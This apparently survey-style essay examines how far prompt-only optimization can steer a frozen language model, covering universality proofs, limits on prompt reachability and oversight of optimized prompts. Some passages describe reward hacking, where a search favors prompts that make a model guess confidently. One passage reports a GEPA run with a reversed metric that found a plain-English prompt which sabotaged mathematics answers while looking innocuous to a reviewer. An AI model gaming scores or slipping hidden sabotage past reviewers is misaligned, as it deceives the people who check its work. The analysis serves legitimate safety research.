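# Prompts as an unrestricted search space for language-model behavior

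## What it means to let an optimizer change only the prompts

A prompt optimizer is a program that improves an AI system by rewriting the text its language model receives. It proposes new wordings, runs the system with each one on example tasks, scores the results with an automatic measure (the metric), and keeps the wordings that score better. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change during the search. In text-only optimization, the optimizer may edit prompts, worked examples or written memory, but not weights, program code, tools or permissions.

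Engineers mostly limit an optimizer to prompts because doing so is cheap and works with models they cannot retrain. The limit also looks like a safety measure, since an optimizer that can change only prompts seems to have less room to turn a system into something its owner did not want. How much less depends on how far a frozen model's behavior can move when only its input changes, which is not obvious because a language model treats its input as instructions.

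### From prompt to behavior

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each input gives one output. Most working systems instead draw the token at random, with a "temperature" setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the prompt optimizer of that name, used temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 for its two models, so the same prompt could give different answers on different runs. Theorists usually assume greedy decoding because it lets them define precisely what prompts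 can do. An output is reachable if some prompt within a stated length makes the frozen model produce it.

A model trained only to predict the next token in raw text may well continue a request with more requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, until the most likely continuation is an attempt to carry out the request. Applications put their general instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's message and that developers train the model to prioritize. Because of this training, a prompt optimizer can change every later output by adding one sentence to the system prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

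A language model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, so anyone can write it out as text. A soft prompt consists of vectors that a training procedure learns directly and feeds to the model in place of tokens. These vectors generally match no entry in the vocabulary, so nobody can write them out as text. The standard examples are Li and Liang's "prefix-tuning" and the "prompt tuning" of Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, both from 2021. Text-only optimization allows only hard prompts, but it can still produce unreadable prompts, which are token strings that steer a model reliably while making little or no sense to a person.

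### A pipeline and its editable parts

Many systems call a language model several times for one task. For example, to answer "How many people lived in 2011 in the archipelago that contains the parish of Curral das Freiras?", a system might first search using the question itself and find an article about the parish. One model call summarizes that article. A second call uses the question and the summary to write a new search query, which should be about Madeira, the archipelago, rather than the parish. A third call answers the question using the results of the second search. This two-search pipeline is a simplified version of one that Agrawal and colleagues optimized on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

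Their notation for such a system is $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$, where $M$ is the list of modules (the model calls), $C$ is the control flow that determines when each module runs and passes outputs between them, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the system's input and output formats. Each module is $M_i = (\pi_i, \theta_i, \mathcal{X}_i, \mathcal{Y}_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the prompt, including any worked examples, $\theta_i$ is the weights, and $\mathcal{X}_i$ and $\mathcal{Y}_i$ are the module's own input and output formats. A task is a pair $(x, m)$, in the example a question and its reference answer, and the metric $\mu$ scores the system's output between 0 and 1.

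Agrawal and colleagues write the general problem as a search over prompts and weights together, so that they can compare methods that change one or the other. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, writes down the text-only version, with $\Pi_\Phi$ for all the prompts and $\Theta_\Phi$ for all the weights:

$$\Pi_\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi_\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi_\Phi,\Theta_\Phi),\,m)\big]$$

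The optimizer looks for the prompts that give the highest average score over tasks drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$, with the weights fixed. It can use at most $B$ rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system. The search is restricted to prompts because only $\Pi_\Phi$ appears under the "arg max". Weight training, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, would put $\Theta_\Phi$ there.

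| Part | In the example | May the optimizer edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts $\pi_i$, with worked examples and any written memory | Instructions to the summarizer, the query writer and the answerer | Yes |
| Weights $\theta_i$ | The parameters of the model behind all three calls | No |
| Control flow $C$ | Search, summarize, write a query, search again, answer | No |
| Formats $\mathcal{X}_i, \mathcal{Y}_i$ | The query writer takes a question and a summary and returns a query | No |
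| Tools and permissions | The search engine and the articles it covers | No |
| Metric $\mu$ | Agreement with the reference answer | No |

The query writer's prompt, for example, started as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt is a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, tells the module to look for the missing but connected document, warns against paraphrasing the question, and gives the population of Madeira as an example. With all the pipeline's prompts optimized, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 38.0% to 69.0% with GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and from 42.3% to 62.3% with the small open model Qwen3 8B. Chen's run with Qwen3 8B gave nearly the same result, 40.3% to 63.3%. Changing only the prompts can therefore improve a system's accuracy substantially.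 But a competent engineer might have written the query writer's new instructions after watching the pipeline fail for an afternoon, and the gain is not evidence that prompts can produce every kind of behavior.

Even when the control flow $C$ is frozen, changing a prompt can change which steps the system runs. $C$ may call modules or tools conditionally, depending on what earlier modules wrote, so a new prompt can send the system down a branch it rarely took before. This is fairly harmless if the branch calls a search engine, but it might not be if the branch calls a tool that sends email.

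The word "text" can also mislead, because program code is text too and the same style of search works on it. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) let an optimizer rewrite any string that a program can score, including the whole code of an agent. An agent evolved in this way raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Flash model on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 32.5% to 89.5%. Optimizing only a prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 46.7% to 60.0%. The tasks and models differ, so the two gains do not measure how much improvement is lost by changing only prompts. They do show that this restriction has to be defined by what a string is used for, since prompts and code can both be stored as text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same distinction to permissions,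 arguing that "text edit" does not adequately describe a short edit that gives a system access to files if the edit's main effect is to expose the answer key.

### Why accept the restriction

There is a strong practical case for optimizing only the prompts. Many developers rent their models through an interface and can't change the weights, and *p1* (2026) describes prompt optimization as a lightweight alternative to changing them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's optimization runs for GPT-4.1 mini across six benchmarks. Changing only the prompts also leaves other applications that share the model unaffected. The model keeps whatever safety training its developer gave it, although a new prompt may bypass that training.

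It matters more for oversight that people can read the result. Wahi notes that a team can version a prompt, inspect it, compare it with its predecessor and roll it back. Teams can also roll back weights by restoring an old checkpoint, but they cannot read the difference between two checkpoints and delete the part they dislike. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for DSPy, an open-source framework for building such pipelines, gives a small example. The task is to write haiku, and the metric checks, among other things, for few adjectives, few articles and no first person. Optimization raised a small model's score from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that a larger model scored with the original prompt. The original instruction was one line. The new one, saved in an ordinary file, asks for very sparse adjectives, minimal articles and no first-person pronouns, so a reader who had never seen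 the metric could infer much of it from the prompt.

Someone who reads the prompt still may not know what the model will do with it. Wahi separates artifact constraints, which limit the text itself (its length, wording, or number of edits), from behavioral constraints, which limit how far the model's outputs may change and must be checked by testing. One added line can change behavior a great deal, while a long addition may do almost nothing. Letting an optimizer change only the prompts is by itself a loose artifact constraint.

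The hope that limited parts can make AI safer is older than prompt optimization. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could supply even very advanced AI as a collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. On this view, strong optimization for a bounded task can make a system safer by removing abilities the task does not need, much as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, provided the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. A pipeline of prompted modules looks like a set of such services, but optimizing its prompts does not remove abilities, because a frozen model keeps all of them whichever prompt it is given. Optimizing the whole pipeline on outcomes also adjusts each module to raise the final score, whether or not the change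 fits the module's own job. If the outcome is something like revenue, the bounded modules may together act as the open-ended optimizer that the design was supposed to avoid. Drexler warned more generally that coupled services might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and he considered systems built to maximize money a particularly hard case. Restricting the optimizer to prompts is one way of trying to keep both the outcome-driven tuning and the bounds.

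### The objection that text is a program

A programmer who can edit her Python files but not the Python interpreter is hardly confined. If a language model is an interpreter and the prompt is its program, then an optimizer that can edit only prompts is in the same position, and the restriction may limit very little.

Researchers already describe prompts as programs. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) call prompting "natural language programming" and present a system in which prompts inside a Python program read its variables and direct its control flow. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), an unmodified coding agent edits the prompt as if it were source code and consults recorded runs as if they were a test suite. Researchers have also proved that a suitably built fixed model can carry out any computation its prompt describes.

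The comparison is imperfect because Python executes exactly what the file contains, while a language model does what its training makes likely, which is usually but not always what the prompt asks. Designers of prompt languages account for this difference. *Imprompt* (2026) defines a language whose programs compile into prompts, and neither of its two compilation strategies relies only on the model following the prompt. One constrains which outputs the decoder may produce, and the other splits the program into separate model calls so that outside code enforces the order of the steps. Similarly, the prompts in Cheng and colleagues' system can access the program's variables because the surrounding software allows it. All of these mechanisms belong to $C$ or to the permissions, which a text-only optimizer may not change.

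Whether the objection succeeds depends on which question one asks: whether a prompt for some behavior exists, whether a search would find it, or whether a reviewer would notice it. If no prompt of the permitted length produces the behavior, the restriction prevents it no matter how good optimizers become. If such prompts exist but searches miss them, the protection lasts only until someone builds a better search. If searches do find them, the only remaining protection is that a reviewer might notice them.

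Suppose the answer module in the Madeira pipeline should answer "I don't know" when the second search fails. A short prompt can certainly make it guess confidently instead. But if the correct figure is in neither the weights nor the retrieved articles, a prompt can make the module give that figure only by including it, and a prompt of limited length can hold only so many figures.

Even if a prompt that produces a given behavior exists, an optimizer may not find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and GEPA's budget for HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B was 6,871 rollouts. What a search finds depends on where it starts, how it proposes changes and, above all, what the metric rewards. If the metric only compares answers with a reference, admitting ignorance always scores zero while guessing sometimes scores one, so the search may favor a prompt that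 makes the model guess. That would be metric gaming, which the literature calls reward hacking, because the score would rise without the system doing its intended task any better.

A reviewer might well approve "Always give a specific answer", since it looks like sensible advice about style. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues produced a stranger case by reversing the metric, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail at mathematics without contradicting the task. The prompt it found keeps the original instructions and scatters trivia among them: honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river, dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Because this search was set up to cause failures, the result is not evidence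 that ordinary optimization drifts that way. But the prompt is entirely in plain English, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could have predicted the effect by reading it, even though the trivia would probably have seemed odd.

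## Can a fixed model run any program given as a prompt?

The idea that one fixed device can run every program is older than electronic computers. Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that sits on one cell, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine reads a coded description of another machine from its tape and simulates it. Its table stays fixed, so giving it a new job only requires changing the tape. By the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, Turing machines can carry out any mechanical procedure, so a universal machine can run any algorithm. Its table can be small, and in 2009 Neary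 and Woods published one with 15 states and two tape symbols.

If a frozen language model can work as a universal machine, with the prompt as its tape, then someone who can edit only the prompt can make the model compute anything computable. The prompt would then be almost literally a program.

### A transformer built to run prompts

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a theorem of this kind about prompting. Write $\Gamma$ for a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models), $\varphi$ for a function and $x$ for its input. There is a single finite $\Gamma$ such that every computable $\varphi$ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

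$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of } \varphi.$$

Here "tokenize" only converts the input into the model's tokens, and "readout" only extracts the answer from its output. The theorem is strong because one fixes $\Gamma$ first, then the prompt for $\varphi$, and then the input. $\Gamma$ cannot have memorized all the functions, because there are infinitely many, and the prompt cannot list all the answers, because there may be infinitely many inputs.

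The prompts are machine code written in $\Gamma$'s vocabulary of 23 tokens. Most of the tokens are instructions, or parts of instructions, that move a head along one of two tapes, write a bit, jump or halt. The code represents the input 0 as 10 and the input 1 as 11. For example, the program `AR A? + + + @ A1 # A0 #`, plus a start and an end marker, flips a single bit. It moves the head on tape A to the right, and if the cell there holds a 1, it jumps three instructions ahead, writes 0 and halts. Otherwise it writes 1 and halts.

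As $\Gamma$ runs, it outputs a token for each instruction it carries out and records whether each jump happened. It has no actual tape, but its attention layers, which look back at earlier tokens, reconstruct one from this record. $\Gamma$ needs on the order of $t \log t$ tokens for a computation that takes a Turing machine $t$ steps.

Qiu and colleagues designed $\Gamma$'s weights for the proof instead of training them, and its vocabulary contains no words. The theorem therefore shows that a universal promptable transformer can exist, but leaves open whether Llama, GPT or Qwen is one. The paper presents the result as a theoretical foundation for prompt engineering in practice, which seems too strong because prompt engineers work with models trained on human text. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, with a number of digits that grows slowly with the length of the run. *Constant Bit-size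 Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) removes the need for growing precision, again with a transformer designed for the purpose, but the context window (the text the model can take in at once) must still be long enough for the computation.

### A universal machine run on Llama 4

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed that an existing model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, can run a universal machine if it has the right system prompt and a suitable loop around it. Meta has released the model's weights.

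The machine is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963 and that works much like a language model. A Lag system keeps a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two, finds the rule for that pair, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The string acts as a queue, so every part of it eventually reaches the front.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* how to translate any Turing machine into Lag rules. Each Lag symbol combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and a marker that helps move the head. Their translation of the 15-state machine had 2,027 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues use a version with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All the rules output one symbol except 14, which output two so that the string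 can grow when the machine runs out of tape.

The table below shows how the 2024 translation carries out one step of the Turing machine. When the machine reads a 1 in state D, it should write 1, move left and enter state E. The tape holds 1, 1, 0, and the head is on the second cell. 1[D] means a cell that holds 1 with the head on it in state D, L marks a leftward move in progress, and # marks the end of the tape.

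| Step | String | Pair the model receives | Symbol it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1[D], 0, # | 1, 1[D] | 1 |
| 2 | 1[D], 0, #, 1 | 1[D], 0 | 1[E,L] |
| 3 | 0, #, 1, 1[E,L] | 0, # | 0 |
| 4 | #, 1, 1[E,L], 0 | #, 1 | # |
| 5 | 1, 1[E,L], 0, # | 1, 1[E,L] | 1[E] |
| 6 | 1[E,L], 0, #, 1[E] | 1[E,L], 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0, #, 1[E], 1 | 0, # | 0 |
| 8 | #, 1[E], 1, 0 | #, 1[E] | # |
| End | 1[E], 1, 0, # | | |

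Step 2 applies the machine's own rule. Step 5 moves the state to the cell on the left, step 6 clears the old marker, and the remaining steps only rotate the string.

In step 2, Llama receives the system prompt followed by the codes for 1[D] and 0, each of which is a pair of tokens. Llama has to answer with the code for 1[E,L] and then a stop symbol. Ordinary software appends the answer to the string, moves the window along by one symbol and calls the model again. The system prompt contains the universal machine's complete rule set, so Llama has to find the right rule and copy its output. The program and its data are in the string that passes through the window.

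Lewandowski and colleagues found the system prompt by automated trial and error, combining a description of the task with feedback on the rules Llama got wrong. This amounts to a prompt optimizer whose metric is the number of correct rules. With the final prompt, greedy decoding and fixed random seeds, Llama executed all 1,857 rules correctly.

The 1,857 tests cover every input the model can receive during a run, whereas ordinary tests leave some inputs unchecked. The model receives only the system prompt and two symbols, a properly formed string never produces a pair outside the rule set, and the same input always gives the same output. If the string matches the Lag system's string at one step, a correct answer makes it match at the next, so by induction it matches for the whole run, however long. The Lag system reproduces the 15-state machine, which can reproduce any other machine.

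The proof holds only for the particular model and prompt. The group had earlier found a working prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google has since retired that model, so outsiders can no longer check the result. Anyone can repeat the check on Llama because its weights are public.

The argument is sound, but it applies even to very simple models. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which is a lookup table of the symbols that follow short sequences, can also be universal under this decoding loop. Universality in this sense does not distinguish Llama from a lookup table, and it is weak evidence about what else Llama might do when an optimizer rewrites its prompt.

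### Computing power and programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues also repeated the demonstration with untrained networks, whose weights they set at random and froze. Instead of using a system prompt, they trained two small networks around the frozen one, an encoder that turns each Lag symbol into a vector and a decoder that turns vectors back into symbols. They trained this pair, called a codebook, until the frozen network gave the right output for every rule. They tried three kinds of network, including an attention network, with 30 random initializations of each. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run produced a working codebook within 20,000 training iterations, and some took only about 1,000.

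They conclude that a language model has its computing power before any training, and that training adds programmability, the ease with which someone can find a prompt that produces a desired behavior. A trained network responds to English instead of requiring the specially constructed code that an untrained one needs. On this view, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also mainly improve programmability, because the model then does by default what would otherwise take a carefully engineered prompt.

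The distinction is useful, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it first appears to. The codebook assigns 64 numbers to each of 249 symbols, so about 16,000 values can be adjusted to satisfy 1,857 rules. The network was untrained, but the codebook was fitted to exactly the behavior the test required. The codebook also isn't a text prompt, so a text-only optimizer could not have produced it.

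"Programmability" is also a broad term. Universality guarantees that some program would make an untrained network answer the question about the population of Madeira, but that program would have to contain the census figure, English vocabulary and grammar, and a method for interpreting questions. It could be an entire trained language model, weights included, written into the string together with the code to run it. The claim that training adds "only" programmability is therefore true in a sense that counts supplying a whole trained model as programming.

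The same trade-off applies in a milder form to a trained model, since the prompt must contain whatever the weights lack. Universality sets no limit on how long that prompt may be. The practical limits on prompt length and on learning new tasks through prompts are separate matters.

### Fixed weights that need more than text

Two other results from 2026 also attribute surprising power to fixed or random weights. Both depend on inputs that a text-only optimizer cannot supply.

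*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) shows that one frozen transformer can imitate every transformer with a given number of layers and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), if the embedding matrix, which converts input tokens into vectors, can be chosen for each imitation. The matrix contains the weights of the transformer to be imitated, and the frozen network routes them to the right places. The paper constructs such a network using only zeros and ones as weights, and proves that random weights also work with probability 1.

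The construction needs vectors with on the order of $H^L d$ coordinates, where $H \geq 2$ is the number of heads per layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the head dimension, because the embedding must keep track of every path through the heads. For 32 heads and 32 layers, a common size for small open models, $H^L$ is about $10^{48}$, while real models use vectors with a few thousand coordinates. Any construction that reproduces the target's attention patterns provably needs at least $H^{L/2}$ coordinates, which is about $10^{24}$ in this case.

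Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a solution can exist and still be hard to find by training. One task required the network to follow a chain of three look-ups in a sequence. Using only attention layers, the design their proof covers, they trained the embedding and output matrices around the frozen zero-and-one network. It reached 39.2% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for a fully trained transformer and 20% for guessing. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimization. Accuracy rose to 100% when they added residual connections and layer normalization, two standard components that stabilize training, but their proof does not cover layer normalization.

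Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, leave the embedding alone and add a soft prompt in front of the input. Their network has a single attention layer with random weights. They prove that a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any function in a broad class, roughly those whose values do not change too abruptly. The soft prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method, which estimates the value at a point $x$ from $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ by averaging the known values and giving nearby examples more weight:

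$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right) y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right)}$$

The number $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. An attention layer already computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so we only need to choose the prompt vectors so that the $i$-th one gets the right weight and contributes $y_i$. This means solving a small system of linear equations for each vector. If the model's parameters are random and the vectors have enough coordinates, the system almost surely has a solution.

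Each soft-prompt vector thus stores one example, so greater precision requires a longer prompt. For the smoothest functions in the class, halving the average squared error takes roughly four times as many vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and 64 times as many if they vary in ten. The result covers function approximation, which is weaker than running arbitrary programs, and the proof does not apply to hard prompts.

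| Result | Frozen model | What steers it | Could a text-only optimizer supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Transformer designed for the proof | Program in a 23-token code | Yes, but only for that model |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, trained model | Llama 4 | System prompt and a long input string | The text, but not the loop around it |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, untrained models | Random networks | Learned codebook of vectors | No |
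| Liu and colleagues | Designed or random transformer | Embedding matrix | No |
| Hsu and Lai | One random attention layer | Soft prompt | No |

### From the proofs to a working system

The Llama result is therefore the most directly relevant to text-only optimization. Whether it applies to a deployed system depends first on the software around the model.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of universality, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, do not describe a single deployed model at all. These proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the task, so in effect they use a different model for each input length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) draws the same line between a family of models and one fixed model. For a fixed model with a fixed window, Cui and colleagues show that computing power depends on context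 management, the method that decides which tokens the model sees once the text no longer fits:

- If the software replaces older text with a summary, as the compacting commands in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI do, the system has only a constant amount of memory. It cannot even decide in general whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical.
- If the software appends exactly one symbol per step and moves the window along, memory is proportional to the length of the input.
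- If it can append one or two symbols per step, as in the Llama demonstration, the system can be fully universal.

In the notation for pipelines, all of this belongs to the control flow $C$, which a text-only optimizer may not edit. The pipeline that answers the Madeira question calls each of its three modules once and stops, and rewording its prompts can't add a loop that feeds a module's output back to it thousands of times. But Cui and colleagues point out that a system whose software can run Python is universal whatever the model is. If the owner has given an agent a Python tool, a prompt may be able to direct it to write and run almost any program, and showing this requires no theorem about transformers. Whether text works as an unrestricted program therefore depends heavily on the permissions someone has already granted.

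The memory objection by itself is weaker than it sounds, because laptops also have finite memory and people still reasonably call them general-purpose computers. A window of many thousands of tokens has an enormous number of possible states, so the constant-memory limit will rarely matter for a task that fits inside it.

Speed and accuracy matter much more. In the translation by Schuurmans and colleagues, moving the head one cell to the left takes $2n$ model calls for a string of $n$ symbols, which is why the example above took eight. The string circulates in one direction only, so moving one cell to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$ calls. For a string of 1,000 symbols, that is about 998 million calls for one step of the simulated machine. If the model made one random error per billion calls, it would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one symbol wrong during that step, and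 the procedure has no way to repair the string afterwards. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid random errors by using greedy decoding and fixed seeds, whereas the GEPA experiments used random sampling. A more efficient translation might need far fewer calls, but long exact computations would still require more reliability than sampled text offers.

The constructed transformer also needs repeated decoding. Qiu and colleagues note that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps cannot even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Limiting each module's output to a few hundred tokens therefore also limits how much computation its prompt can trigger.

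A prompt that produces a given behavior can exist and still be hard to find. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when a model fails to produce some computable behavior, one can in principle blame the prompt. They acknowledge that long prompts with little structure are hard to search for and that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice. Their own search had unusually favorable conditions, because they knew the right answer to every test and could write all the answers into the prompt. A programmer who already has an algorithm can translate it into a Lag string mechanically, without any search. A prompt optimizer usually has only a score and some feedback on its failures, and universality does not determine how hard its search is.

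Universality also differs from reachability, which is whether some prompt can make the model produce a given output directly. Reachability matters more to someone worried about what an optimized prompt might make a system do. In the demonstration, Llama only outputs codes from a fixed list of 250, one for each Lag symbol and one for the stop symbol. A program running on it could compute the text of any email, but someone would have to decode the output to read it. The proof does not show that some prompt makes Llama write that email directly. A harmful change in behavior also doesn't require universal computation. For example, the one-sentence instruction that would make the Madeira pipeline guess needs only one model call.

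## What prompts of limited length cannot do

Universality proofs assume that a prompt can be as long as its program requires. A real prompt has to fit into a context window, and an owner may set a tighter limit. Under any such limit, most outputs longer than the limit have no allowed prompt that produces them, whatever the model.

### Counting prompts and outputs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, ten-token prompts and $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, hundred-token outputs. For a given input, greedy decoding turns each prompt into exactly one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in $10^{423}$ of the hundred-token outputs. Including shorter prompts barely changes this, because there are 50,000 times fewer prompts of nine tokens than of ten.

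With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of up to $k$ tokens can produce at most a fraction of about $V^{k-n}$ of all $n$-token outputs. This limit holds for any model, whether it is excellent or has random weights.

Random sampling loosens the limit only slightly. One prompt can lead to many outputs, but at most 1,000 of them can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, since the probabilities add up to 1. At most about $10^{50}$ outputs can each reach that probability with some ten-token prompt.

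The same reasoning applies to a system's behavior across many inputs. Suppose an owner wants one prompt to produce a particular list of yes-or-no answers to 200 questions. There are $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible lists, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in $10^{13}$ of them.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens holds at most about 1.6 million bits. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, hold up to 128 billion bits, about 80,000 times as many. In principle, training the weights can therefore select among far more behaviors than prompting can.

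But a large change in behavior may need very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters. Each number scales a fixed random pattern of changes to the network's weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 13 tokens. Training them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In a second experiment, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. Training 13 numbers raised its average over six math benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

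This doesn't show that a 13-token prompt could achieve the same result. But 208 bits are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so the frozen weights must already have held most of what it needed. Comparing maximum capacities is therefore a poor guide to the changes people care about.

### Deciding whether a prompt exists

A counting argument shows that most long outputs cannot be produced by a short prompt, but it does not show whether a particular output can be. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that determining this for a particular output can be extremely hard.

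They define a task as a list of $N$ queries $x_i$ with required answers $y_i$, and put the same prompt $P$ in front of every query. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(y_i \mid P, x_i),$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid P, x_i)$ is the probability that the model outputs exactly $y_i$ and then stops. A lower loss means that the right answers are more probable. The prompt may have at most $c\,\ell^d$ tokens, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants.

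Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given transformer has a prompt, within a length limit, that keeps its loss on a given task at or below a given maximum. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model. But a fast method for deciding in every case whether a suitable prompt exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result holds even for a task with a single query, and also under greedy decoding.

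The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about prompts. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". For each instance of 3-SAT, Yu and colleagues build a small transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. Its attention layer computes what share of the text each token makes up. A variable counts as true if its token has a large enough share, and as false if the token is nearly absent. The required answer is a fixed sequence of tokens, and each step becomes probable only if the corresponding clause is true. A prompt that produces the whole answer therefore encodes a solution to the 3-SAT instance. Conversely, anyone who has a solution can write such a prompt by repeating the tokens of the true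 variables many times.

NP-completeness describes worst-case difficulty. The transformer in the proof changes with each 3-SAT problem, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to find prompts for one particular model such as Llama. Engineers also routinely solve large 3-SAT problems that arise in practice. Prompt optimization doesn't require finding the best prompt, and Yu and colleagues note that their result does not cover searches that settle for a local optimum, meaning a prompt that small edits no longer improve.

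The theorem is perhaps a bigger problem for someone who wants assurance than for someone who wants a good prompt. A model's owner may want to know that no prompt within the length limit makes the model produce some forbidden output. A single example would prove that such a prompt exists, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove in general that none does, and many failed searches do not prove it.

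### Prompts that are too short or too long

Two more of their theorems depend on the weighted average that an attention layer takes over the earlier tokens. A model with fixed parameters can give one token only so much more weight than another, so any fixed passage's share of the average shrinks as the text around it grows.

A prompt has little effect on most of a long answer if its length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example like the square root of the answer's length. Yu and colleagues compare the model's scores for the next token with and without the prompt. At the $i$-th token of the answer, the difference is at most a constant times $\text{len}(P)/i^u$, for any $u$ below 1. The prompt may change the scores for the early tokens a lot, but in a long enough answer the average loss per token barely changes.

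This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because the loss on each token is measured with the earlier part of the answer given. Suppose the required answer is a long essay in French and the user writes in English. The model is unlikely to begin in French, but after ten French words it will continue in French with or without an instruction. "Reply in French" therefore matters only for the first few tokens, so it hardly affects the average loss even though it changes the entire output. A small change in the average can also be a large change in total. Over 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.01 per token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times more probable.

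Very long prompts have the opposite problem, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If the prompt is much longer than the query and the answer, the query contributes almost nothing to the average, so two queries of the same length that end in the same token get nearly the same response. For $N$ such queries with $N$ different answers, each longer than its query, the loss cannot fall much below $\ln N$, the loss from picking one of the $N$ answers at random.

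Yu and colleagues combine this dilution with the counting argument to prove their most general limit. For every fixed transformer, there is some task that no prompt can make it solve. The proof needs only two queries of equal length. The required answers share a long opening and differ only in the last token, which should be A for the first query and B for the second. Yu and colleagues choose an opening that no prompt below a certain length can elicit, so the prompt has to be long. Because the query sits between a long prompt and a long answer, it has almost no influence on the model's prediction of the last token. The probabilities of A after the first query and B after the second can then add up to only slightly more than 1, so the model cannot be confident and right in both cases. This limit does not apply if the answers have a maximum length. For a given set of queries, one can then design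 a transformer that returns any answers up to that length, given the right prompt.

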